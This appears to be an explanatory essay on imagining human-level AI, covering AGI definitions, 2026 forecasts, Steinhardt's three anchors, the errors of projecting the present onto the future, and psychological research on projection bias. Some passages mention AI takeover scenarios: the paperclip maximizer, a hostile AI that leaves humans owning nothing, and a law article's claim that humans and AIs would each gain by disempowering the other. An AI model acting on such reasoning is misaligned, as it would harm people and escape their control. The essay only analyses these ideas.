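# Imagining a world with machines as capable as humans: thought experiments, analogies, and the habit of projecting the present onto the future

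## What is being imagined, and why imagination is needed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, means machines that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as a skilled person. Economists, philosophers and AI companies have argued for years about how such machines would affect work, science and politics. Nobody has seen a world with these machines, so the arguments rely on imagined cases, comparisons with earlier inventions, stories that give dates for future events, and estimates. In all of these, people tend to assume without good reason that features of today's world will last.

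An office manager who tries to picture human-level AI may well imagine her own office with a better chatbot. The same forty people still meet every Tuesday at ten, but the chatbot no longer makes mistakes, so everyone finishes the reports by lunch. But if the software can do what the forty people do, it is unclear why the office still needs them, or why a competitor with the same software would wait for a weekly meeting before acting. In *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be*, Steve Newman describes a chief executive who learns of a rival's new product at 2:00 in the morning, with customers' AI representatives calling a minute later. He objects to pictures of a future "just like today" with one thing changed, whether the change is good health for everyone or a robot uprising.

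### Three definitions

Newman uses the term "artificial workers" for a system, or several together, that can do most jobs at least as well as a skilled person. He counts housework as work, and his examples range from planning a marketing campaign to cleaning a toilet, so the machines need hands, though these can be fairly clumsy. He thinks a robot that swaps its battery every hour and could never do a physical therapist's work could still manage most construction, farm and car-repair jobs. He leaves aside whether the machines really think or feel.

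In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research organisation Forethought considers a narrower machine, an AI that can "meaningfully substitute for human research labour". Forethought measures AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers needed to make an equal contribution. It focuses on research because all new technology depends on it, and argues that a machine good at this one occupation could compress decades of progress into years or months.

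*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) sets a much stricter test. The system must be on the market and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, so later improvements made with AI's help do not raise the standard. A system that outperformed nearly every lawyer and engineer but was only average as an actuary would fail, as would one that could do everything but cost ten times as much as a person.

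Older definitions, which Jasmine Sun traces in *agi (disambiguation)*, vary as much. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably, which makes human-level AI a matter of degree. Holden Karnofsky, of the funder Open Philanthropy, preferred the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, even if it lacks many human abilities. Sun concludes that AGI is more a worldview than a milestone. She expected some company to declare that AGI had arrived, and the outside world to look much the same as the day before. OpenAI has since come close to declaring this. *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (International Business Times, 2026) reports the company's claim that GPT-6 Astra began the "AGI era".

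One system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, in Hindustan Times, reports that an Anthropic engineer asked the model for a prototype operating system. Over eight days the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents that wrote, tested and reviewed the code, and the result booted on a laptop. If this account, which comes from Anthropic, is right, the model did work that would otherwise have needed a team of engineers. On a generous reading, it then meets Forethought's definition, at least for research that consists mostly of software.

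Fable 5.2 does not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none reached Epoch's standard for an employee. Because the definition covers every occupation, falling short in one line of work is enough to fail it. Fable 5.2 is even further from meeting Newman's definition, since it scored 64.9 percent on a benchmark with a *simulated* two-armed robot. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, has called the model "jagged AGI", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

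### Where AI stands in late 2026, and when experts expect AGI

As of late November 2026, the leading AI systems do long tasks well when a computer can check the answer, but do noticeably worse when the work requires judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, rates tasks by how long they take people. On its original chart, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR had models design new evaluations, however, its staff judged none of them useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Expert forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) range from already here to the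 second half of the century. In an October Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, 22.3 percent said that AGI exists, another 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 3.9 percent thought it impossible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, now estimates 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is 2050.

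Part of this gap comes from the definitions. Cybernews asked about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. That is a far lower bar than being able to do every non-physical occupation. Some forecasters give no definition. The last prediction in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is simply "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) asks how anyone will score it a year from now.

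Different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, though. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his proposed test, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity. That looks no easier than outperforming the best tenth of actuaries, yet his date is about two decades earlier than the panel's median, so he and the panel must also disagree about the pace of progress. Hassabis has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments take the matter seriously. Experts who answer identical questions differ widely too. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute roughly half of the variation in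 the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

The 2050 figure is the median date for AGI assuming it arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80 percent chance. On the same assumption, the experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. Multiplying by 80 percent gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, though this is only rough because it combines medians of separate answers. The panel also answered in April and May, before the autumn's models came out, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasters of the past 18 months had expected slower progress than occurred.

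Some of what people once had to imagine can now be measured. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Both groups still had a person in charge, so the result concerns better assistants, and replacing researchers would be a further step. We still have to imagine a firm in which software does most of the jobs, or ten years of science done mainly by machines.

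### Five tools for the same question

People fill in the missing part in several ways, which are worth distinguishing. Suppose the question is what happens to science once machines can do a researcher's job.

- A thought experiment is an imagined case that one follows through to see what would happen in it. Imagine that all the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 had come within ten years, and ask how governments would have coped.
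- An analogy is an argument that because two things are alike in known respects, they are alike in a further one. The steam engine began as a pump for coal mines and ended by freeing economic growth from population growth, so software that begins as a research assistant might free discovery from the number of scientists.
- A scenario is a concrete story of how events could unfold, usually with dates. In March 2029 a drug company hands its chemistry department to 10,000 copies of one system, and by Christmas the regulator has more applications than it can read.
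- A forecast is a claim with a probability or a date that people can score afterwards. There is a one-in-three chance that regulators will approve twice as many new drugs in 2035 as in 2025.
- A quantitative model derives its answer from explicit quantities and assumptions. If the computing power for running AI grows 2.5-fold a year and becomes ten times as efficient, AI research effort grows 25-fold a year.

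The compressed century and the multiplication come from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The steam engine comes from the journalist Derek Thompson, whom Newman quotes. The drug-company story and the odds on approvals were invented as illustrations.

Thought experiments, scenarios, forecasts and models should be judged by different standards. A thought experiment need not describe anything likely. A scenario can identify a mechanism worth worrying about even if all its dates are wrong, but a forecast should be judged on whether its dates are right. A model should be judged on its assumptions. Forethought's figure holds if current trends continue until AI research effort equals human research effort. If each counts as 1 at that point, and human effort grows by 4 percent a year, as Forethought estimates, then a year later AI effort is 25 and human effort is 1.04. The total is about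 thirteen times the original 2. Science would not necessarily go thirteen times faster, and Forethought expects smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

Writers move from one tool to another, sometimes within a page. Forethought presents its compressed century as a thought experiment and then argues that something like it is likely to happen, which is a forecast and needs its own evidence. A reader who found the story vivid may not notice the change. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives readers more specific inputs to examine in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Its model estimates the arrival date of the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The original version of the model used METR's measurements of task length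 to estimate how much computation reaching that point would take, so anyone who distrusts those measurements knows which input to dispute.

### Steinhardt's three anchors

In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt (2022) considers whether we can predict future AI simply by studying existing systems and extending the trends. He uses "anchor" to mean a reference class that is broadly similar to future AI and can be used to make predictions about it. He proposes three anchors, which are current systems, humans and thought experiments, and finds fault with each.

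AI systems acquire new abilities as they grow, without anyone designing them in, so a person who imagines future systems only by extending the behaviour of current ones will miss these abilities. Forethought's comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much that person could miss. GPT-2 wrote grammatical text that meant almost nothing. GPT-4 came about four years later, with 100,000 to a million times as much effective training computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms), and could answer sophisticated questions about law and science.

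Using humans as the anchor means listing what people do well and machines do badly, and assuming that later machines will catch up, but this leaves open how soon. People who make this comparison are also tempted to treat machines as more like humans than they are. Steinhardt finds this way of reasoning intuitively persuasive, but its track record is mixed at best. One commenter objected that a thinking machine belongs in a class with humans and almost nothing else, and that those who expected AI to resemble the brain had predicted its development better than their critics. Another replied that AI systems can fail on altered inputs that look unchanged to a person, which suggests that they process information quite differently from humans.

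Steinhardt mainly has in mind a thought experiment that treats the machine as a perfect optimizer and considers what it would do. In the best-known example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an AI given the task of making paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclip factories. Such conclusions clash with what people see in present systems and lack the intuitive appeal of comparisons with humans, but Steinhardt values them because they are independent of both. However, the thought experiment leaves out most of what researchers know about real neural networks, such as that they often generalize in natural ways and that researchers can examine their internal workings. He thinks people who reason mainly from this thought experiment end up too pessimistic.

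Steinhardt also thinks thought experiments tend to get details wrong. Early ones featured a single AI far more powerful than any other technology of its time, whereas he expected many systems with a range of abilities. He seems right so far. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that the leading models are level on Artificial Analysis's scores when Fable 5.2 runs below its maximum setting.

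In a follow-up, *Anchor weights for ML*, Steinhardt weighted the anchors by how much he trusts them: 4 for current systems, 3 for complex systems such as brains and economies, 2 for thought experiments and only 0.3 for humans, who are a single example. These are one person's judgments, and a commenter doubted that such weights mean much without a specific question. Steinhardt cares more about the ratios. He would accept two to one between current systems and thought experiments, in either direction, but many people seem to him to use five to one or worse, which he considers indefensible. The office manager with her better chatbot is well past five to one. Steinhardt wants her to consider the other anchors while still looking at present systems, since *More Is Different for AI* argues that well-chosen experiments on them can tell us a lot about future ones. If he cannot strongly rule out a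 hypothesis from one of his top three anchors after an hour's thought, he gives it at least a 30 percent chance of eventually gaining support from the other two.

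## What it means to project the present onto the future

The office manager with her better chatbot is projecting the present onto the future, and she could be making any of at least five mistakes. She may assume that AI will improve only at its recent pace, that nothing else will change before it arrives, or that later machines will have her chatbot's faults. She may also assume that the law and people's wishes will stay as they are, or that a firm with no staff is too strange to be likely. A person can avoid one of these mistakes and still make the others, and each resembles a way of reasoning that is sometimes sound.

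### Holding the rate of change constant

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) contrasts an "intuitive linear" view of progress with a "historical exponential" one. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. Kurzweil thinks even experts tend to assume the pace of the last few years will continue, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line.

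METR found that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every four months. Suppose this continues, and that today's models can do a task that takes a person one working day. Two years contain six doublings, so models would then be able to do tasks that take 64 working days, or about three months. Someone with the linear view notices that the length rose by half a day in the last four months, adds another half day for each of the next six periods, and expects four-day tasks (1 + 6 × ½ = 4).

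Kurzweil writes that in 1990 biochemists doubted that anyone could transcribe the whole human genome in fifteen years, because they had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. At that pace the job would take 10,000 years, but if the amount transcribed doubles every year, fourteen years would be enough. Sceptics of the internet in the mid-1980s saw tens of thousands of connected machines and the capacity to add a few thousand a year, but the number was doubling annually, which means a thousandfold increase in a decade.

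Assuming a constant rate causes little error over short periods. One month into the example above, the exponential guess is 1.19 and the linear guess is 1.13. The linear guess can also be the better one over long periods if the curve flattens. If the doubling stops after eight months, the quantity ends at 4, which matches the linear guess, and the exponential guess is 16 times too high. If it stops after sixteen months, both guesses are wrong by a factor of four. So anyone who prefers the exponential guess needs a reason to think the doubling will last.

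Kurzweil acknowledges that people can also make the opposite mistake of expecting change too soon, as in the railway mania of the 1830s and the internet bubble of 1997 to 2000. He seems to have made it himself. In 2003 James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that the drugs would be available in five to ten years. That deadline passed about a decade ago, and the weight-loss drugs now in wide use work largely by making people want to eat less.

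Kurzweil claims more broadly that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring around 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, finds this absurd, because it would mean that within about 27 years, all the technological change of the twentieth century would fit into eight hours. He appears to get this figure by extending Kurzweil's illustration, in which twenty years' worth of progress takes fourteen years and the next twenty years' worth takes seven, and halving the time at each further step. But a rate that doubles every decade is only about six and a half times its starting value after 27 years, so the calculation is unfair to Kurzweil. Bess makes a stronger point when he says that exponential patterns last for a while in isolated parts of history, such as the density of circuits on a chip.

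*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* criticizes Kurzweil for leaving out the many technologies that did not follow his law, and a commenter replied that this criticism is not much use without examples. The economy as a whole may be an example. Its doubling time shrank for thousands of years, but the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, notes that the shrinking seems to have stopped around 1960.

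### Holding the rest of the world constant

Someone can predict the pace of AI correctly and still imagine it arriving in today's world. *The first type of transformative AI* calls this picture "present reality + AGI" and recommends working out which changes AI will bring first, because early changes could make people better or worse able to deal with more powerful systems later. Kurzweil gives the example of the fear that much longer lives will lead to overpopulation and exhaust the world's resources. He thinks this fear ignores the wealth that other technologies will create. But predictions about those technologies can also be wrong. He expected that devices in the 2020s would make almost any product from cheap raw materials, and they have not appeared.

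Kokotajlo tried to do this systematically. He collected possible developments by brainstorming, asking other people and consulting lists such as Wikipedia's list of emerging technologies. He then kept those that seemed plausible and likely to matter for AI safety or policy. His final list has more than forty entries in six groups: inputs to AI, technical tools, human effectiveness, attitudes toward AGI, precursors to AGI, and shifts in the balance of power.

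Many entries on the list would change what AGI does when it arrives. If there is a lot of spare computing hardware when researchers work out the software, they can use much of it immediately, and the system's influence could grow very quickly. If the software needs expensive custom chips, they can't copy it to many other machines. Better persuasion tools could help governments control their populations. An earthquake or terrorist attack could destroy a technology hub and scatter the leading AI project.

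The list comes with a button that generates a random future. The reader gives each entry a probability of happening, in a way that matters, before advanced AI, and the button uses these probabilities to draw a set of events. Kokotajlo wanted the events chosen at random because he distrusts how people, including himself, usually write scenarios. They start with a feature they find important and fill in the past to justify it, "whereas in the real world the future flows from the past". Because the button treats the entries as independent, it can draw events that contradict each other. He suggests redoing silly futures or tossing a coin between conflicting entries.

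His alternative is to work in five-year steps. The reader enters probabilities for the next five years, draws a future, revises the probabilities based on what happened, and draws again. A random number determines whether AGI has arrived. In the future he wrote up, AGI arrived in 2029. He calls the exercise a brainstorm and says he spent only a few seconds on each probability he supplied.

Some items on the list are no longer hypothetical. Kokotajlo suggested in 2020 that software might complete code the way phones complete text messages, and multiply programmers' productivity. Six years later, according to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 coordinated the writing of a prototype operating system. Anyone who had imagined AGI arriving in the world of 2020 would have left out the programming tools that now help to build it.

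Assuming the rest of the world will stay the same is more reasonable the sooner one expects AGI. If it comes next year, there is little time for a new ideology to spread through a country or for genetic engineering to change the researchers. Someone who accepts the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 has to allow for more than two decades of other events. It is also fine to ignore changes that don't affect the question, such as changes in marriage when estimating how much electricity a million copies of a system would use.

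### Judging future machines by the faults of present ones

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. Kurzweil uses him to illustrate sceptics' habit of assuming that humans will always be better at whatever AI still does badly.

*Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI* describes the same habit among AI experts. When asked about the dangers of AGI, they think of existing systems and scoff, while members of the public think of machines from fiction, which have goals and act on them. The evidence is one writer's reading of public statements and a half-remembered remark, so we can't tell from it how common this is. According to the post, which dates from the time of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, systems then seemed harmless because they had little capacity to act in the world,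 thought only briefly and about what users had asked, and had no lasting goals. Leading models now work for days on one project and direct other models, so two of those three reasons have weakened.

Faults in present systems carry over to future ones when their causes do. According to the post, present systems do provide some evidence about AGI if developers build it out of them, but that evidence is incomplete. Some errors become rarer as companies train larger models, so it would be odd to expect them in a machine ten years from now. Other faults come from the design. For example, a language model normally stops learning when its training ends, so it does not pick up a job over months as a new employee does. Nobody knows whether fixing this will take an ordinary research advance or an entirely new approach. It is reasonable to cite this fault as a reason to expect AGI later, but it would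 be a mistake to treat it as a permanent limit.

### Holding laws, property, politics and values constant

Many people who expect machines to do all the work also expect shares, courts and elections to carry on as before. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, set off a long dispute about this. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. But robots can use the extra hammers, so with full automation, they argue, nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

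They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The coefficient for income in the United States is 0.42 before redistribution, and the highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. After full automation they expect about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. If the rich kept saving more and earning higher returns, it would keep rising. They conclude that a steep global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent this.

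All of this requires that people keep owning what they own. Kulveit (2026) argues in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that most economic writing about AGI changes the numbers but wrongly holds the structure of society fixed, and he names the essay as an example. He points out that a property right is often a row in a database and depends on a state that is able and willing to enforce it. Assuming that property is stable therefore means assuming something about who holds power.

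Economists also take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares humans living among far more capable machines to a five-year-old living with her parents. Her parents can change what she wants, often just by pointing out consequences. The division between capital and labour may not hold either. A farmer can learn a new task and a tractor can't. An AI might learn and make decisions like the farmer, while its owner buys and copies it like the tractor.

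Zvi Mowshowitz has also argued that capital owners are unlikely to keep their property and shareholder rights in such a world. *On Owning Galaxies* attacks the belief that people will one day trade OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies, which it attributes to "a huge lack of imagination for the future". One commenter replies that property could survive, though this is only one of many possibilities. If AI turns out hostile, nobody will own anything. An AI aligned with what is morally good might redistribute everything, but the commenter says that current research does not aim for that kind of alignment. AI might instead follow its company's specification as the company intended, which the commenter thinks it does now, and existing property arrangements could then last if the specification protects them.

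Animal advocates are having a similar argument about food. Some expect AGI to make cultivated meat (meat grown from cells) cheap, but expect factory farming to continue because farm lobbies will keep winning bans on the new product. They see no obvious way for AGI to reverse those politics. A sympathetic critic replies that there is no obvious reason the politics of 2026 would still have any force. Each puts the burden of proof on the other. The lobby's influence comes from farmers' money and votes, so its future influence depends on what happens to both when machines can run the farms and a cheaper product exists. A ban might protect the farmers' income for a while, but it is hard to see why it would do so indefinitely if machines have transformed everything else.

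Economists have good reason to keep institutions fixed, because doing so lets them study one mechanism at a time. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that he kept losing track of the argument even in Trammell and Patel's essay. That argument involves how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, who earns which returns, who really pays a tax, and whether countries can cooperate. Adding the future of the state would have complicated it further. Pascual Restrepo (2025) asks only what happens to growth and wages when computing power can do all economically valuable work. In his model, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. The model describes pay but does not determine who will own the computers.

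Some economists argue that people will keep their jobs through comparative advantage, because even a superior worker can't do two things at once, so it makes sense to leave some tasks to others. Kulveit objects that an AI's owner can start another copy, so human labour is worth no more than the copy costs, which might be a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion using standard economic tools.

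Kulveit accepts narrow models as long as economists clearly mark their assumptions, but he objects to presenting a narrow model as a picture of the whole future. If ten separate considerations could each overturn a result, and the usual view of each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6 percent. That figure assumes the ten are independent, which they probably are not, since if property survives, courts and states probably do too. If all ten were right or wrong together, the chance would be 60 percent. Economists who wanted their work to be relevant more often would also have trouble publishing it. An economist commenting on *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* reports that reviewers hate unfamiliar setups, and that small changes to existing models are much easier to publish.

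Trammell and Patel say that they are only exploring what follows from Piketty's model, and they do not take democracy for granted. They acknowledge that a robotic army could make revolutions easier to suppress, but answer that people who are no longer needed for production might still have power because they could do great damage, for instance with engineered viruses. However, they make a forecast in their subtitle, where they call Piketty "probably right about the future". They also advise readers who want their heirs to own a significant share of the world to start accumulating capital as early as possible. That advice is good only if the heirs' property claims will still be honored, so Kulveit's complaint seems fair on this point.

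### Treating the unfamiliar as improbable

In October 1903, a New York Times editorial estimated that a flying machine would take between one and ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew 69 days later. Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and Enrico Fermi's team achieved a controlled chain reaction in 1942. Writers on AI call this kind of reasoning the absurdity heuristic, which means judging how unlikely a claim is by how strange it sounds. These cases are hand-picked, and plenty of other inventions that sounded absurd never worked.

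Assuming that the future will resemble the present often gives the right answer, because a very strange world usually requires many things to happen. If it requires five independent events, each with an even chance, the chance of all five is about 3 percent. The assumption fails when the strange world requires only one or two fairly likely events. A company without employees sounds like science fiction, but it may require little more than software that can do the employees' jobs and an owner who wants to save money. A 2050 that looks like today can require more coincidences, since every trend now under way would have to stop.

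Kokotajlo ran into this problem with his button, which generated possible futures from the probabilities he gave to various events. He once decided that those probabilities were too high because the futures were too crazy. He may have been right, since a list of forty upheavals at 30 percent each produces about a dozen in a typical future, and he could reasonably doubt that so many would happen. But he could not tell from the craziness alone whether his probabilities were wrong or the future really will be that eventful. Counting comparable upheavals in past decades would have been a better check.

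### A test for assumptions of continuity

Someone who expects a feature of today's world to last should be able to explain what causes it and why that cause would remain once machines can do what people do. Weekly office meetings don't pass this test, because they exist to let busy people exchange information, and copies of a program can share what they know at any hour. There is a stronger reason to expect long drug trials to last. If researchers need to know whether a treatment is safe over ten years of use, part of the delay comes from the human body, and smarter researchers can shorten it only by finding something else to measure.

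Even Newman thinks that restrictive zoning laws might outlast poverty. He may be right, because homeowners who dislike new construction near their homes vote for such laws, and human-level machines would not remove their dislike or their vote. But this assumes that elections will still decide what people may build, which needs its own defence.

The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, expects people to rebuild nearly every institution, but slowly, because "human bottlenecks are slow". He says the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity optimally, and he expects strong AI to take less time, but thinks a year or two is out of the question. How long the bottleneck lasts depends on its cause. Human-level machines would remove a delay caused by a shortage of skilled people, but a delay caused by people who are slow to approve changes would last as long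 as those people kept the authority to approve them. A regulator could keep that authority for decades, but a company might give it up within months if its competitors had stopped waiting for human approval.

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks that AIs with property of their own would leave human property alone, because once expropriation becomes normal, every owner has to fear being next. Humans would not have to be useful for this to work. As he explained to Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, people could live entirely off their investments, and AIs would still respect their ownership to avoid disrupting capital markets. This mechanism could survive human-level machines, but it depends on AIs seeing a threat to human owners as a threat to themselves. Colonial powers took land from the people they conquered while keeping property fairly secure among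 their own citizens, and AIs might similarly take human property while respecting each other's.

Assadi's argument also requires a large change in the law, since AIs cannot now own anything. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, argues for a similar change. It claims that under present law, humans and AIs would each do best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, and that giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue would give both sides a reason to trade instead. If that is correct, leaving property law unchanged would make people more likely to lose their property.

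## Why people do it: the psychological evidence

Psychologists and economists have found several habits of mind that could lead people to project the present onto the future. People misjudge their own future tastes, expect to change less than they will, and underestimate exponential growth. They also build imagined scenes from remembered ones and soon stop noticing what is new. The best-known experiments were about snacks, favourite bands, pollution figures and a pandemic, and none involved picturing a world with human-level machines. Anyone who uses these findings to explain mistakes about AGI has to argue that people would make the same mistakes when thinking about AGI, which is easier to argue for some findings than for others.

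### Misjudging future tastes

People who shop for food on an empty stomach tend to buy too much. Loewenstein, O’Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, treat this as one case of a general error. People usually know which way their tastes will change, but they underestimate how far, so they expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones too closely. The three economists call this projection bias and express it in a formula:

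predicted utility = (1 − α) × true future utility + α × utility in the present state

Utility here means how much satisfaction a person gets from something at a given moment, and α, a number between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the bias. Someone with an α of 0 predicts her future tastes correctly, while someone with an α of 1 expects hers to stay exactly as they are now.

Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 8 points to an office worker late in the afternoon, when she is hungry, and 2 points just after lunch. An apple is worth 6 points at either time. Just after lunch, she orders a snack for late afternoon the following week. If her α is 0.4, she expects the chocolate to be worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 points, so she orders the apple. When the afternoon comes, she would rather have the chocolate.

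Read and van Leeuwen ran a field study much like this in 1998. They approached office workers either after lunch or late in the afternoon and let them choose a snack to receive a week later, at one of the same two times. The percentages are the shares of workers who chose an unhealthy snack.

| | Will be hungry next week | Will be full next week |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
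| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

People allowed for how hungry they would be, but not enough. Among those who would be full later, 42 percent of the people who chose while hungry wanted the unhealthy snack, compared with 26 percent of those who chose while full. Using these percentages in the formula in place of utilities gives an α of about 0.3 for the hungry choosers and 0.4 for the full ones, though this is only a rough illustration because a share of people is not a utility.

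People misjudge other people's tastes in a similar way. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted an average of $6.37 for it, while people without one would pay only $1.85. The researchers paid both groups for accurate guesses about the other group's price. The owners guessed $3.93 and the non-owners $4.39, so each group's guess was about halfway between its own price and the other group's actual price.

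Larger changes produce the same pattern. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, healthy people predict that they would rate life on dialysis 0.39, but dialysis patients rate it 0.56. Another study followed people waiting for a kidney transplant. A year later, those who had received one reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, while those still without one reported a higher quality of life than they had predicted. Loewenstein and colleagues think this happens largely because people underestimate how well they will adapt. The gap between patients and healthy people doesn't seem to come from using the scale differently, since it grew when other researchers made the scale more precise. Getting healthy people to think carefully about adaptation brought their predictions closer to what patients reported.

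Projection bias therefore bears on the assumption that people's wishes will stay the same. It makes people *overestimate* how much a change in their circumstances will matter to them. Someone who loves her job may find a world without jobs unbearable to think about, while someone who hates his may imagine permanent bliss. If the dialysis results are a guide, both are probably exaggerating, because they are judging that world by the tastes they have while they still have jobs.

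It is less clear that people would predict even the direction of change correctly. The office workers had been hungry thousands of times, but nobody has spent a decade among machines that can do everything a person can. Loewenstein and colleagues mention noise as a possible exception to their rule, since people seem to expect to get used to it but find it more and more irritating. There could be more such exceptions if, as Kulveit argues, AIs can change what people want.

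### The end-of-history illusion

People of every age seem to think they have changed a lot but will change little from now on. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) tested this on more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They recruited most of them through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and at least 80 percent of the participants in the main studies were women.

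In the first study, 7,519 people filled in a short personality questionnaire. Half then answered it again as they would have ten years earlier, and the other half as they expected to ten years later. The psychologists compared the change that 30-year-olds predicted with the change that 40-year-olds reported, and did the same for every other starting age from 18 to 58. The younger group consistently predicted less change than the older group reported. The results were similar for basic values, such as success and security, and for preferences, such as a favourite food or hobby.

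A smaller study of 170 people measured the mistake in dollars. Some said how much they would pay today to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, and the average was $129. Others said how much they would pay to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform in the coming week, and the average was $80.

These findings depend on the older group remembering correctly. Memory may exaggerate how much people have changed, so the younger group's predictions could be accurate. The psychologist Christian Jarrett raised this objection within days of the study's publication. In *The "end of history illusion" illusion* (2013), he wrote that the effect would be easier to believe with data on actual change.

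Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to answer the objection with data on 3,808 American adults who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two sets of answers was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. Among their own participants, agreement was 0.51 between present and remembered answers, and 0.65 between present and predicted answers. So people seemed to remember about the right amount of change and to predict too little.

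This check is weaker than it looks. People answer a questionnaire slightly differently from one day to the next, so their answers to two tests ten years apart would differ somewhat even if nobody had changed. The French participants described their present and past selves in one sitting, which removes most of that noise, yet their answers differed just as much, so they may well have exaggerated how much they had changed. The question about best friends is more convincing, because most people can remember who their best friend was ten years ago. People of all ages are unlikely to have kept their best friends and falsely remembered replacing them.

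Researchers have since compared people's predictions with what happened to the same people later. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, used a survey in which 2,390 Americans rated their lives from 0 to 10, predicted their rating in ten years, and rated their lives again nine years later. About 38 percent predicted the right amount of change, 26 percent too much and 36 percent too little, so most people did not have the illusion. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analysed the same survey and concluded the opposite, that people systematically underestimate how much their satisfaction will change.

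Both sides calculated correctly. Someone who rates her life at 7, expects an 8 and ends up at 5 has underestimated the amount of change, because she expected to move one point and moved two. She was also too optimistic about its direction, because she expected an improvement that never came. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, confirmed that people predicted an average change of 0.82 points, ignoring direction, and experienced 0.97. When direction was counted, people in their thirties, forties and fifties expected too much improvement, and people in their seventies expected too much decline. The gap in the amount of change is only about 0.15 of a point on an 11-point scale, and day-to-day noise in the answers would account for some of it.

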